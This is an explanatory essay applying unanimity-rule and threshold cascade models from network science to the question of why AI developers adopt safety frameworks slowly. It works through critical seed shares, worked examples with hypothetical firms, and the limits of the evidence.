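# Do unanimity cascades explain why safety standards spread slowly among AI developers?

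## What is a unanimity cascade, and why might it apply to AI safety standards?

In a unanimity cascade, a practice spreads through a group of firms, with each firm adopting it only after every firm it depends on has done so. The idea comes from network research, where three physicists described it in 2007 as a simple model of innovation. It is an appealing explanation for the slow spread of AI safety standards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on how they will test those models and limit the dangers. But the policies are largely voluntary, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they vary substantially in scope and enforceability. If each company were waiting for the others to act, we would expect roughly this kind of slow, uneven spread. Whether companies do wait in this way is a separate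 question, and the answer depends on which companies each one waits for and how many of them must act first.

### Four firms

In a hypothetical supply chain, a cloud company rents computers to a developer, the developer trains an AI model on them, a software firm uses the model to build a note-taking product for doctors, and a hospital buys the product. Someone asks all four to adopt the same rules for reporting security incidents. The developer won't sign up until the cloud company has, because many of the incidents it would have to report start on the cloud company's machines. The software firm waits for both the cloud company and the developer, and the hospital waits only for the software firm.

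A tie is a link along which one firm waits for another. This network has four ties, all one-way. The software firm has an in-degree of two because it waits for two firms, and the cloud company has an out-degree of two because two firms wait for it. Suppose the cloud company is a seed firm, meaning it adopts at the start without waiting for anyone. The developer then adopts in the first round, the software firm in the second, and the hospital in the third.

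The outcome changes if the developer also waits for the software firm because it sees little point in a reporting scheme that its own customers ignore. The cloud company adopts as before, but no one follows. The developer and the software firm are now waiting for each other. Both are holdouts, firms that have not adopted and so block whoever waits for them, including the hospital. None of the four opposes the reporting rules. If the developer and the software firm were each willing to adopt once half of the firms they wait for had done so, the cloud company's adoption would be enough for both to adopt at once.

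### The rule itself

The exact rule is due to Lambiotte, Thurner and Hanel (2007), in *Unanimity rule on networks*. Time runs in rounds. In each round, every firm that has not yet adopted looks at all the firms it waits for, and it adopts if all of them had adopted by the round before. A firm that has adopted never goes back. Write $x_i(t)=1$ if firm $i$ has adopted by round $t$ and $0$ if it has not, and let $N_i$ be the set of firms that $i$ waits for. Then

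$$x_i(t+1)=\max\Big\{x_i(t),\ \prod_{j\in N_i}x_j(t)\Big\}.$$

The product is 1 only when every $x_j$ is 1, so a single holdout makes it 0. Once the ties and the seed firms are fixed, the process is deterministic. In the physicists' illustration, two of seven nodes start active, a third becomes active in the first round and a fourth in the second, and all seven are active by the fourth round.

Read literally, the rule lets a firm that waits for nobody adopt at once, because no other firm can hold it back. Lambiotte and colleagues also considered the opposite reading, in which no influence ever reaches such a firm and it never adopts. The two readings gave very different results on some networks. For companies, it is probably sensible to distinguish being free to adopt from being willing to. A firm that waits for nobody becomes a seed firm only if it wants the practice for its own reasons,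 or if somebody makes it adopt.

How far adoption spreads also depends on whether the ties between firms are mutual. If every tie is mutual, the spread stops after one round, because any two neighbouring holdouts wait for each other indefinitely. *Studies in the physics of evolution* (2007) showed this for a closely related rule. Adoption can spread further through one-way ties, but if the seed firms are scattered at random, it reaches every firm only when their share is above some critical level.

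Lambiotte and his co-authors called their rule "very extreme" and thought one consequence unrealistic: adoption slows down as firms acquire more ties. They expected that a softer rule, under which a firm adopts once some fixed number of its neighbours have, would still require a critical mass of early adopters but would not slow adoption as ties increase.

### From crowds to networks

The unanimity rule is the limiting case of a family of rules known as threshold models, and the softer rules in that family are older. The classic source, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), deals with choices, such as joining a riot or a strike, whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter treated it as the point at which the benefits of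 joining begin to exceed the costs.

His best-known example has 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

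If $r(t)$ is the share of the crowd that has joined by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at or below $x$, then $r(t+1)=F[r(t)]$, and the process stops where $F(r)=r$. Small changes in $F$ can move that stopping point a long way. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just above that value, it jumped to nearly 100.

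A group's average willingness to act is a poor guide to what the group will do. In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. In the network simulated in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (2026), all eleven agents adopt when their thresholds differ, but only the four initial adopters do when every agent has the average threshold. An industry could therefore fail to adopt a safety standard that most companies say they favour, simply because at some point too few have adopted it to meet any remaining company's threshold.

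In Granovetter's crowd, everyone watches everyone else. A unanimity rule would almost never produce a riot there, because if all 100 people had a threshold of 99, a riot would need 99 instigators. The same rule is much easier to meet when each member watches only a few others, as firms usually do, and later models put the thresholds on networks. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) sorts this literature by who the relevant others are and how many of them are enough. On a network, the relevant others are a firm's neighbours, which might be its customers and suppliers. Some economists set the threshold as a fixed number of neighbours, and others as a share. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) is the usual starting point for the work with shares, and asks when behaviour that begins in a finite group can spread through local ties to an infinite population.

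Unanimity can be expressed as a share of 100% or as a number equal to the firm's in-degree. The distinction between shares and numbers matters when a firm gains a partner. If the firm needs three adopters, one more partner gives it another chance to reach that number. If it needs half its partners to adopt, the extra partner makes little difference on average. If it needs all of them, each new partner can block the firm's adoption by not adopting.

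*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) expresses thresholds as shares of neighbours. A single adopting neighbour can tip a firm with $k$ neighbours only if the firm's threshold is no higher than $1/k$. Unanimity means a threshold of 1, so a lone seed firm can directly move only firms that wait for it and no one else ($k = 1$). In the first version of the four-firm example, the firm it could move was the developer.

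Watts also answered the objection that real decisions are messier than yes or no. He pointed out that drafting a treaty is complicated, but once the text exists, a country either joins or stays out. A yes-or-no model fits signing a pledge or publishing a safety policy fairly well, but it fits security less well, since a company can do a little, a lot, or anything in between.

### The hypothesis as an argument

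Applied to AI, the claim that a unanimity cascade explains the slow spread of safety standards rests on three premises:

1. Waiting. Whether a firm adopts a safety requirement depends on whether certain other firms have adopted it.
2. Unanimity. The firm holds out until all of those others have adopted, and most of them will not do.
3. Delay. This waiting is the main thing that holds adoption up, so that the firm would have adopted sooner had the others done so.

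Each premise can be false even if the one before it is true. Companies might watch their competitors closely but adopt a standard once half of them have. Or they might refuse to adopt it until every competitor has, yet engineering problems might cause most of the delay and would have taken just as long to solve if everyone else had already adopted it.

Evidence for waiting has to show more than companies adopting at around the same time. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are responding to the rain, and hardly at all to one another. A new law could play the part of the rain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require the safety frameworks that companies first promised voluntarily, and a burst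 of new frameworks just before a legal deadline would say little about who was waiting for whom. Granovetter added that a threshold model loses its interest, and has in effect been falsified, when most people's thresholds are 0% or 100%, because in his scheme the first group acts regardless of others and the second never acts at all. (A 100% threshold on a network is different. It covers only the firms that a given firm waits for, so those firms can meet it.)

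Unanimity is the easiest of the premises to disprove. If a firm adopts a standard before all the firms it was supposed to be waiting for have done so, the rule is wrong about that firm. But an analyst must know beforehand which firms those are. Otherwise anyone can defend the rule by deciding afterwards that the holdout never counted. If the firm adopts promptly once the last holdout has, that would support the hypothesis as an explanation for the delay, while a further year of inaction would suggest cost, difficulty or indifference.

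### Rivals and trading partners

"Partners" is a slippery word here, because it can cover two sets of firms with quite different reasons to wait.

Rival developers may wait to adopt safety standards because safety takes money and time that a competitor can spend on getting ahead. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) considers a laboratory that adopts a demanding set of research norms on its own. It takes on the burden of disclosure, documentation and hostile checking of its results, and gets nothing in return while its competitors decline to do the same. Anterola and colleagues describe how, when one company adopts weaker conditions for triggering its safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes certain commitments contingent on what competitors do.

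Competition might make a developer wait until all its rivals adopt a standard, or only until enough of them do. Anthropic's policy contains an argument for the first possibility, that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If so, one reckless rival is enough to stop everyone else from adopting. But a rival far behind the leaders doesn't set their pace, and each competitor that adopts presumably makes adopting slightly less of a disadvantage. It seems at least as plausible that a developer would adopt once well under 100% of its rivals had.

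Suppliers and buyers may also wait because some requirements work only if both sides meet them. A hidden label identifying a picture as AI-made achieves little unless the developer attaches it and the websites that display the picture can read it. The original motivation for the unanimity rule was similar, since nobody can produce a car without both the wheel and the motor. Unanimity is a fair description of the problem when a requirement depends on both sides in this way, at least until the firm can replace the partner that is holding it up.

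A rule that binds all developers from the same day removes much of their reason to wait for one another, but it does not help a hospital whose software cannot read the labels. Buyers can also break a deadlock among developers. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, once the norms appear in procurement rules, a laboratory that adopts them alone can recover the cost through sales.

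One company may belong to both sets. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a catalogue by the research organisation METR, covers twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to others on that list, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers while building their own models. A tie between two of these companies could therefore be competitive, commercial, or both, and evidence that a company is waiting for a competitor does not show that it is waiting for a commercial partner, or vice versa.

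### Which safety requirements

A safety requirement, in the sense used here, is any practice that a developer, supplier or buyer is asked to meet to reduce harm from AI. The ones that bear most on the hypothesis are these:

- Frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one.
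- Tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers run before they release a model.
- Security for model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work and that a thief could copy.
- Provenance measures such as watermarks, which mark text, sound or pictures as AI-made.
- Disclosure, including published test results and access for outside reviewers.
- Contract and procurement terms, through which a buyer or supplier makes any of the above a condition of doing business.

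Weight security and watermarking differ in how much one firm can accomplish alone. A developer can secure its own weights fairly well whatever others do, but a watermark is of limited use until others can detect it. If waiting for trading partners were the main obstacle, weight security should be further along than watermarking. Yet *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies had done best on provenance and worst on weight security. This counts against the trading-partner version of the hypothesis. It counts less against the version about rivals, since strong security is expensive and slows work down, but cost alone would explain the finding equally well.

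### Has anyone tested it?

No published study appears to have tested the unanimity hypothesis on AI developers. The closest studies measure how much companies have done. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments of 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the companies' frameworks, giving Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. It also found a gap between the median company and the best one on each dimension, large enough to suggest that low scores may reflect choice more than feasibility. Companies with low scores could be waiting for others to act, but they could equally just not care much. Neither study records whether one company held back until another had moved.

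Other researchers have approached the question indirectly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes, as future work, coding successive revisions of laboratories' safety policies and comparing them with competitive events. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models hospitals and clinicians who get stuck when too few others adopt an AI system. The model concerns the adoption of AI itself rather than safety standards, and it has not yet been fitted to data.

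A proper test is possible in principle, because David Dozier ran one on a different subject in a 1970s doctoral dissertation. Granovetter reports that Dozier used records from 23 Korean villages showing the month in which each woman first used family planning, if she ever did. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Even so, Granovetter urged caution, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions they were meant to predict.

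Half of the necessary record exists for AI developers. Companies date their policies, and Anthropic's lists every version back to September 2023. An independent account of whom each company was waiting for is mostly missing. The sample is also small, with twelve companies compared with 23 villages.

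## How many firms must adopt first if the first adopters are scattered at random?

If each firm waits for two others, about half of all firms must be seed firms for a practice to reach everyone. The share rises to two thirds if each waits for three, and to nine tenths if each waits for ten. These critical seed shares are the main quantitative prediction of the unanimity rule. They apply when seed firms are chosen at random and ties run mostly one way. Choosing the seed firms well can lower the shares, and mutual ties raise them.

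### The simulations and the equation behind them

Lambiotte and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 nodes. In the simplest version, they drew one-way ties to each node from K other nodes picked at random. They then activated a random share of the nodes, applied the rule until nothing changed, and averaged the outcome over 100 runs.

They also derived an equation for what should happen. Let $s$ be the share of seed firms, $a(t)$ the share of all firms that have adopted by round $t$, and $n_i$ the share of firms with an in-degree of $i$. Then

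$$a(t+1)=a(t)+(1-s)\sum_i n_i\left[a(t)^i-a(t-1)^i\right].$$

If a share $a(t)$ of firms has adopted, the chance that $i$ randomly chosen firms have all adopted is $a(t)^i$. The bracket is therefore the chance that the last holdout among those $i$ firms adopted in the most recent round. The factor $1-s$ is there because only non-seed firms are left to convert.

The equation becomes much simpler when we add up the rounds. Each round adds a term $a(t)^i$ and the next round subtracts it again, so nearly everything cancels, leaving

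$$a(t+1)=s+(1-s)\,G(a(t)),\qquad G(x)=\sum_i n_i x^i.$$

In words, a firm has adopted by the next round if it was a seed, or if it was not a seed and every firm it waits for has already adopted. Hanel and Thurner (2007), in *Solution of the Unanimity Rule on exponential, uniform and scalefree networks*, gave the equation in this form and applied it to food webs, where a species dies out once everything it eats has died out. Their curves fit extinction counts for six food webs, but they tuned the parameters to fit, and earlier researchers had modeled those extinctions with the same rule. The fit is therefore a check on the mathematics and gives little evidence about whether anything in nature, let alone a company, follows the rule.

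The equation assumes a large network in which a firm's in-degree is unrelated to the in-degrees of the firms it waits for. Lambiotte and colleagues found excellent agreement between the equation and simulations on networks built so that these in-degrees were unrelated, except close to the critical share.

### When every firm waits for two others

With an in-degree of two throughout, $G(x)=x^2$. Adoption stops when $a=s+(1-s)a^2$, which factors into

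$$(a-1)\big((1-s)a-s\big)=0.$$

The two solutions are $a=1$, which is complete adoption, and $a=s/(1-s)$. Adoption starts below both and rises, so it stops at the smaller one. That is $s/(1-s)$ if the seed share $s$ is below one half, and 1 otherwise.

When 30% of firms adopt first, adoption rises to 36%, 39%, 41% and 42% over the next four rounds and ends at 43%. When 10% adopt first, it ends at 11%, or roughly one additional firm for every ten first adopters. The gains are much larger when the starting share is close to one half. Adoption ends at 82% when 45% of firms adopt first, and at 96% when 49% do. Final adoption doesn't jump suddenly at one half, and an industry slightly short of the critical share would look to most observers as if it had adopted the practice.

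The number of adopters at one moment is a poor predictor of the final level of adoption. Starting from 30% seeds, adoption passes 36% after one round and stops at 43%. If that 36% had been randomly placed seeds, adoption would have reached 57%. The firms that joined in the first round were the easiest to bring in, and most of their followers have already been counted. Anyone applying the rule to AI companies would need to know which ones adopted for their own reasons, as well as how many have adopted so far.

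### The general formula

Lambiotte and colleagues inferred from their simulations that the critical share is $1-1/K$ when every firm waits for K others. They gave no formula for networks where this number varies between firms. The formula derived below is based on their equation, but the derivation is not theirs.

Suppose adoption is nearly complete and only a small share $\delta$ of firms are still holding out. A firm that waits for $i$ others then has a chance of about $i\delta$ of being blocked by at least one of them. Averaged over all firms, that is $m\delta$, where $m$ is the mean in-degree. Seeds cannot be blocked, so the share of holdouts in the next round is about $(1-s)m\delta$. Holdouts die out if $(1-s)m$ is below 1 and persist if it is above 1, so

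$$s_c=1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

This looks only at the last few holdouts, but it settles the whole question. The right-hand side of the summed equation is a curve that bends upwards and always passes through complete adoption. If its slope there is no more than 1, it can't meet the diagonal anywhere lower down, and there is nowhere for adoption to get stuck. (If $m$ is 1 or less, any positive seed share will do.)

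Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of people who must be immune to stop a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to $m$ others. Here, holding out corresponds to the disease, and the seed firms correspond to the immune people.

When all firms have the same in-degree $K$, the formula reduces to the $1-1/K$ found in simulations. For random networks with a mean in-degree of 2, it gives 50%, while the paper reports about 48%. The gap probably comes from reading the value off a curve that flattens gradually. With 48% of firms as first adopters, the equation gives final adoption of about 96%, which is hard to distinguish from 100% on a graph, particularly for a finite network.

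*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) also provides independent support. It studies Granovetter's crowd when the share of people with a threshold at or below $x$ is $x^\alpha$, and derives a critical seed share of $1-1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is a whole number K, the two models share one equation, because $x^K$ is also the chance that K randomly chosen firms have all adopted.

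Their other result is less comfortable for anyone who wants to apply this to AI. In a finite group the critical share blurs into a range whose width shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the size of the group. For 10,000 firms that is around five percentage points. For a dozen it is so wide that the idea of a critical share loses most of its meaning. Adapting their exact method to twelve firms that each wait for two of the others, a case they did not consider, gives these chances of complete adoption:

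| Random seed firms, out of 12 | Chance that all 12 adopt |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 8 | 78% |

Six first adopters among twelve firms is exactly the critical share, and whether adoption stalls is close to a coin toss that depends on which firms wait for which others. METR's catalogue of frontier safety policies also covers twelve companies. Whether adoption stalls in one industry of that size is therefore weak evidence about whether enough firms moved first.

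### When some firms wait for more others than their rivals do

Real firms differ in how many others they wait for. Suppose half of them wait for one firm and half wait for three, so that the mean is still two. When 30% of firms are seeds, adoption now ends at 55% instead of 43%. It reaches 69% among firms that wait for one other and 42% among those that wait for three. Adoption rises further when the split is more uneven. If nine firms in ten wait for one other and the tenth waits for eleven, the same share of seeds leads to 84% adoption.

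But the critical share is still 50% in all of these cases, because it depends only on the mean length of the waiting lists. When almost everyone has adopted, each extra firm on a list adds the same small risk of being blocked, whether the extra firms are spread evenly across lists or concentrated on a few. This kind of variation in list length therefore makes it easier to get most firms to adopt, but not the last few.

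That result assumes that the firms with long waiting lists are no more and no less waited for than anyone else. If the two are related, the critical share moves. The general result comes from finance. Amini, Cont and Minca (2011), in *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, proved a theorem about banks that fail when enough of the institutions that owe them money fail. Their theorem covers large random networks with any combination of in-degrees, out-degrees and thresholds, as long as the degrees are not too wildly unequal. (They label the two kinds of degree the other way round.) If each bank fails only when all of its debtors have failed, the mathematics is that of the unanimity rule, and the critical seed share becomes

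$$s_c=1-\frac{\text{mean out-degree}}{\text{mean of (in-degree}\times\text{out-degree)}}.$$

The product matters because the harm a holdout causes is proportional to the number of firms waiting for it. If the firms hardest to satisfy also have the most firms waiting for them, their delays spread widely. The table compares four networks, all with an average of two ties per firm in each direction.

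| Who waits for whom | Final adoption from 30% seeds | Critical seed share |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm waits for two | 43% | 50% |
| Half wait for one and half for three, unrelated to who waits for them | 55% | 50% |
| The same, but three firms wait for each firm that waits for three, and one for each of the rest | 47% | 60% |
| The same, but three firms wait for each firm that waits for one, and one for each of the rest | 87% | 33% |

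The last two rows contain the same firms with the same waiting lists and differ only in who is upstream of whom. For AI, the position of the most depended-on companies therefore matters more than whether hubs exist. A chipmaker or cloud provider that has many customers and waits for few other firms resembles the last row, where adoption spreads easily. A model developer resembles the row above if it waits for its cloud provider, its rivals and its large customers while hundreds of software firms wait for it. To apply the rule to the industry, we would need to know both how many firms each company waits for and how many wait for it.

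### Firms that wait for nobody

Random networks contain some firms with an in-degree of zero, meaning that they wait for no other firm. These made up 14% of firms in the networks with a mean in-degree of 2 that Lambiotte and colleagues simulated. The critical share of about 48% assumes that these firms adopt in the first round. If they instead never adopt unless they are seeds, there is no critical share, because each one that isn't a seed permanently blocks the firms waiting for it. The equation then gives about 72% adoption when half of the firms are seeds, instead of 100%.

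The choice matters even more for the same paper's scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many ties and most have hardly any. If firms that wait for nobody never adopt, the critical share is 1. If they adopt freely, it is 0, because everyone ends up adopting whatever the seed share.

These results don't show that hubs make adoption either effortless or impossible. Lambiotte and colleagues grew the networks one node at a time, and each new node added a single tie. The mean in-degree was therefore just under 1, and the formula above gives a critical share of zero for any such network, with or without hubs. All the ties also pointed from newer nodes to older ones, so no two firms could be waiting for each other. A network with the same hubs but three times as many ties, some of them in loops, could behave differently.

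Firms of this kind exist in AI. A developer with a strong market position may have no particular reason to watch its rivals. The rule doesn't specify whether such a developer wants to adopt, and the prediction can move from one extreme to the other depending on whether it does.

### Stuck or slow?

So far, the rule explains why adoption might be incomplete. But the hypothesis is meant to explain why adoption is slow, and the rule explains that much less well.

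Suppose every firm waits for two others and the seed share $s$ is below one half. As adoption nears its final level, each round multiplies the remaining gap by $2s$, the slope of the summed equation at that level. With 30% seeds, the gap shrinks by 40% a round. When the seed share is above one half, the factor is $2(1-s)$. In both cases, the factor is close to 1, and the gap closes slowly, only when the seed share is close to one half.

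| Seed share | Final adoption | Rounds until adoption is within one point of its final level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1 |
| 30% | 43% | 5 |
| 40% | 67% | 12 |
| 45% | 82% | 24 |
| 50% | 100% | about 190 |
| 55% | 100% | 25 |
| 60% | 100% | 14 |
| 70% | 100% | 7 |

Lambiotte and colleagues give an approximate decay rate of $\tfrac12(1-2s)/(1+2s)$, which would close only about 12% of the gap per round when 30% of firms are seeds. That appears to be a slip, because solving the equation just before it in the paper gives a rate four times as high, in line with the 40% above.

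Their remark that adoption slows as firms acquire more ties holds only above the critical share. When 80% of firms are seeds, about 40% of the remaining holdouts still have not adopted after each round if firms wait for two others, and about 80% if they wait for four. Below the critical share, extra ties make adoption stop sooner. When 30% of firms are seeds and each firm waits for four others, the cascade adds less than one percentage point to adoption and is practically over after one round.

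The size of the group also limits how long a cascade can last. Amini and colleagues note that a cascade among $n$ institutions ends after at most $n-1$ rounds, since at least one must change in every round. Among twelve developers that each respond within three months, a cascade that began with Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 would have finished by mid-2026 at the latest. If companies kept joining slowly and steadily after that, either something other than unanimous waiting would have to be setting the pace, or the companies would have to be very slow to respond.

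The shape of the adoption curve offers a further test of the rule. Under the summed equation, no wave of new adopters is larger than the one before it, whatever the mix of in-degrees, so adoption is fastest at the start and then tails off. (The equation's graph bends upwards, and its slope cannot exceed 1 before the point where adoption stops.) New products and technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If a safety requirement spread that way, it would count against the rule in its pure form.

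Simulations of firms give a similar result. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) compares several reasons why 1,000 simulated firms might adopt a digital technology, and distinguishes slow accumulation from sudden takeoff. Adoption accumulated slowly when firms did not wait for others and each had a small fixed chance of adopting in every period. It typically took 83 periods to climb from 10% to 50%. When firms waited until a large enough share of all their neighbours had adopted, with an average threshold of 70% and 1% of firms adopting at the start, adoption typically stopped at 1.2%.

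The hypothesis could still hold if rounds are long. If a hospital reconsiders its suppliers only when contracts come up for renewal every three years, five rounds take fifteen years, although the contract cycle then causes as much of the delay as the waiting does. Seed firms could also arrive gradually, in which case the pace depends on whatever persuades them. Finally, an industry could be very near its critical share, but nothing in the model pushes it there, and it would be odd if several different safety requirements all fell in the same narrow range.

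In a variant from the original paper, Lambiotte and colleagues considered nodes that pick two others afresh in every round and activate if both are active. Any seed share above zero then leads to complete adoption. Starting from 30%, adoption passes 99% in seven rounds, whereas with fixed ties it would stop at 43%. Starting from 1%, it takes roughly 100 rounds to reach half. So requiring unanimity can delay complete adoption for a long time without preventing it, provided that firms don't keep the same partners throughout.

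### How much depends on unanimity?

If each firm still looks to two others but needs only one of them to adopt before it does, the critical share falls from 50% to zero. With seeds making up 5% of firms, adoption rises quickly along an S-shaped curve, reaching 14%, 30%, 54%, 80% and 96% of firms over the first five rounds. Under unanimity, the same seeds would have left adoption at barely more than 5%.

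Between these extremes, most models still have a critical seed share, but a lower one. In *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013) simulated random networks with mutual ties, in which every node adopts once the same share of its neighbours has adopted. They found a critical seed share for every threshold below 100%. This share rises with the threshold and approaches it as nodes gain ties. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) also reports a sharp switch, which comes later when thresholds are higher. The switch comes earlier and is less sharp when a node's neighbours are often neighbours of one another.

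In these models, final adoption also often changes more sharply at the critical seed share than it does under unanimity, where it rises smoothly. In one case that Ishikawa and Fontanari solved, thresholds cluster around 50%, and final adoption jumps from 25% to 100% at a critical share of only one ninth. Karampourniotis and Sreenivasan (2015) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* that when thresholds vary widely enough, adoption increases gradually with the number of seeds instead of jumping at a tipping point.

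Granovetter's point about averages also holds for simulated firms. With the average threshold held constant, Almirall and colleagues found that a minority of unusually receptive firms could set off a cascade that identical firms could not. But the firms in their simulation paid attention only to neighbours who were outperforming them, and that condition is much easier to meet than unanimity. The pure unanimity rule has no such receptive minority, and the nearest equivalent is a firm that waits for only a few others.

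Researchers disagree about whether unequal numbers of ties help adoption under milder thresholds. In *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that networks with hubs resisted cascades from very small seeds better than more even networks did. Choi and Yu (2019), in *Diffusion of innovations in finite networks*, found the opposite once the average node had eight or more ties. In their account, a seed's neighbours tend to have more ties than average, which makes them harder to persuade, but a few have fewer, and the practice can spread through those and then reach the well-connected nodes from several sides. Choi and Yu think the conflicting results mostly reflect how researchers build their test networks, since this indirect spread fails when most nodes have only one tie. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks*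 (2026), which also lets nodes abandon the practice, found that hubs raise the highest workable threshold by only 0.003 to 0.005.

The effect of adding ties is also unsettled. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) showed that it depends on how many nodes have thresholds near zero. If many do, more ties help a tiny seed of adopters to spread, because each new adopter reaches more of these nodes. If few do, adding ties eventually prevents the seed from spreading. Under unanimity, giving a firm another firm to wait for can only delay or prevent adoption.

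The unanimity rule can be tested without knowing any company's threshold. If the rule holds, then among AI companies with similar resources and views on safety, those with the most partners should adopt last. If those companies regularly adopt early, either they are not waiting for their partners or they need only a few of them to adopt first.

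## Which firms must adopt first when partners wait for each other?

When two firms wait for each other, neither will adopt unless one of them does so without waiting. The same is true of longer loops, such as when firm A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A. For a practice to reach everyone, the seed firms, which adopt without waiting, must therefore include at least one firm from every loop. A handful of seeds may be enough if someone can choose them, especially if a few hubs have most of the ties, but a handful of random volunteers will rarely include a firm from every loop.

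### Twelve firms

An imaginary industry has two cloud suppliers, four AI developers and six buyers. Each developer has ties to both cloud suppliers. Each buyer has ties to two developers, and no two buyers use the same pair, so each developer has three buyers. That makes 20 ties in all. Each developer has five, each cloud supplier four and each buyer two.

The number of firms in this industry that must adopt first depends on which firms wait for which partners. With the same commercial relationships, it can be any number from zero to four.

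### When every tie is mutual

Suppose first that the two firms in every tie wait for each other to adopt. If neither partner is a seed, then neither will adopt, whatever the other ten firms do, as with the developer and the software firm in the four-firm example.

So the seeds must include at least one end of every tie. Mathematicians call such a set a vertex cover. Any vertex cover is also sufficient, because a tie between two firms outside it would have no seed at either end. All the partners of a firm outside the cover are therefore seeds, and the firm adopts in the first round. There is no real cascade, because no firm has to wait for a non-seed to adopt. *On the Complexity of Target Set Selection in Simple Geometric Networks* (Dvořák, Knop and Schierreich, 2024) describes this equivalence as well known and easy to see.

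The twelve firms need exactly four seeds. No firm has more than five of the 20 ties, so three seeds could cover at most 15. Four seeds can cover all 20 only if each has five ties, and only the four developers have that many. They are therefore the only set of four firms, out of 495 possible sets, that works.

Adding more seeds at random helps surprisingly little. Six random seeds include at least one firm from every pair of partners about 3% of the time, and eight do so 15% of the time. Even ten seeds out of twelve fail 30% of the time, because the two remaining firms are partners.

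In a larger network, suppose each firm is a seed with probability $s$, independently of the others. A non-seed adopts only if all its partners are seeds, so the expected final share of adopters is

$$s+(1-s)\,G(s),$$

where $G$ is the same function as for one-way ties, with each firm's number of mutual ties in place of its in-degree. If half of all firms are seeds and each firm has two ties, adoption ends at 62.5%. With one-way ties, 62.5% is only where the first round ends, and adoption continues to 100%, since one half is the critical seed share in that case. With mutual ties there is no critical share short of everybody. Even 90% seeds leave about 2% of firms out.

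Mutual waiting doesn't explain slow adoption well, because it predicts that followers adopt promptly or not at all. If firms that supposedly wait for each other adopt one after another over several years, either each had its own reasons to adopt or the unanimity rule doesn't describe them.

### When waiting runs one way

Now suppose firms wait only for their suppliers. Developers wait for both cloud providers, buyers wait for both of their developers, and the cloud providers wait for nobody. If the cloud providers adopt unprompted, no other seed is needed, because all four developers adopt in the first round and all six buyers in the second.

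A general result covers both this case and the previous one. If every firm that waits for nobody adopts on its own, then a set of seed firms leads every other firm to adopt exactly when it includes at least one firm from every loop in which each firm waits for the next. Such a set is called a feedback vertex set.

Every loop needs a seed, because without one no firm in the loop ever adopts. Some firm would have to adopt first, or tie for first, but each firm waits until the next one in the loop has adopted.

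Every firm will also adopt if the seeds include at least one member of every loop. If adoption stopped with some firms still holding out, each holdout would be waiting for at least one other holdout, since otherwise it would have adopted. Because the number of firms is finite, tracing who waits for whom among the holdouts would eventually lead back to a firm already passed, forming a loop. That loop would contain no seeds, since seeds have already adopted, which contradicts the assumption that every loop contains one.

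A mutual tie is a loop of two firms, which is why a network made up only of mutual ties needs a vertex cover. The supply chain above has no loops, so it needs no seeds beyond the clouds. This assumes that firms that wait for nobody adopt on their own. If neither cloud wants the practice, someone has to persuade both, and the industry needs two seeds.

The answer changes again if competition makes each developer wait for the other three as well as for the clouds. Any two developers that are not seeds will then block each other, so three of the four must be seeds, although any three will do. The fourth adopts in the first round and the last buyers adopt in the second.

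But rivals might not all watch one another. If the four developers wait in a ring, with each watching only the next, one developer's adoption is enough to lead the rest to adopt. The other three adopt one at a time, and the last buyers follow in the fourth round. If three developers all wait for a market leader that waits only for the runner-up, adoption by either of those two companies is enough. So "developers wait for their rivals" could mean that one developer has to move first or that nearly all of them do.

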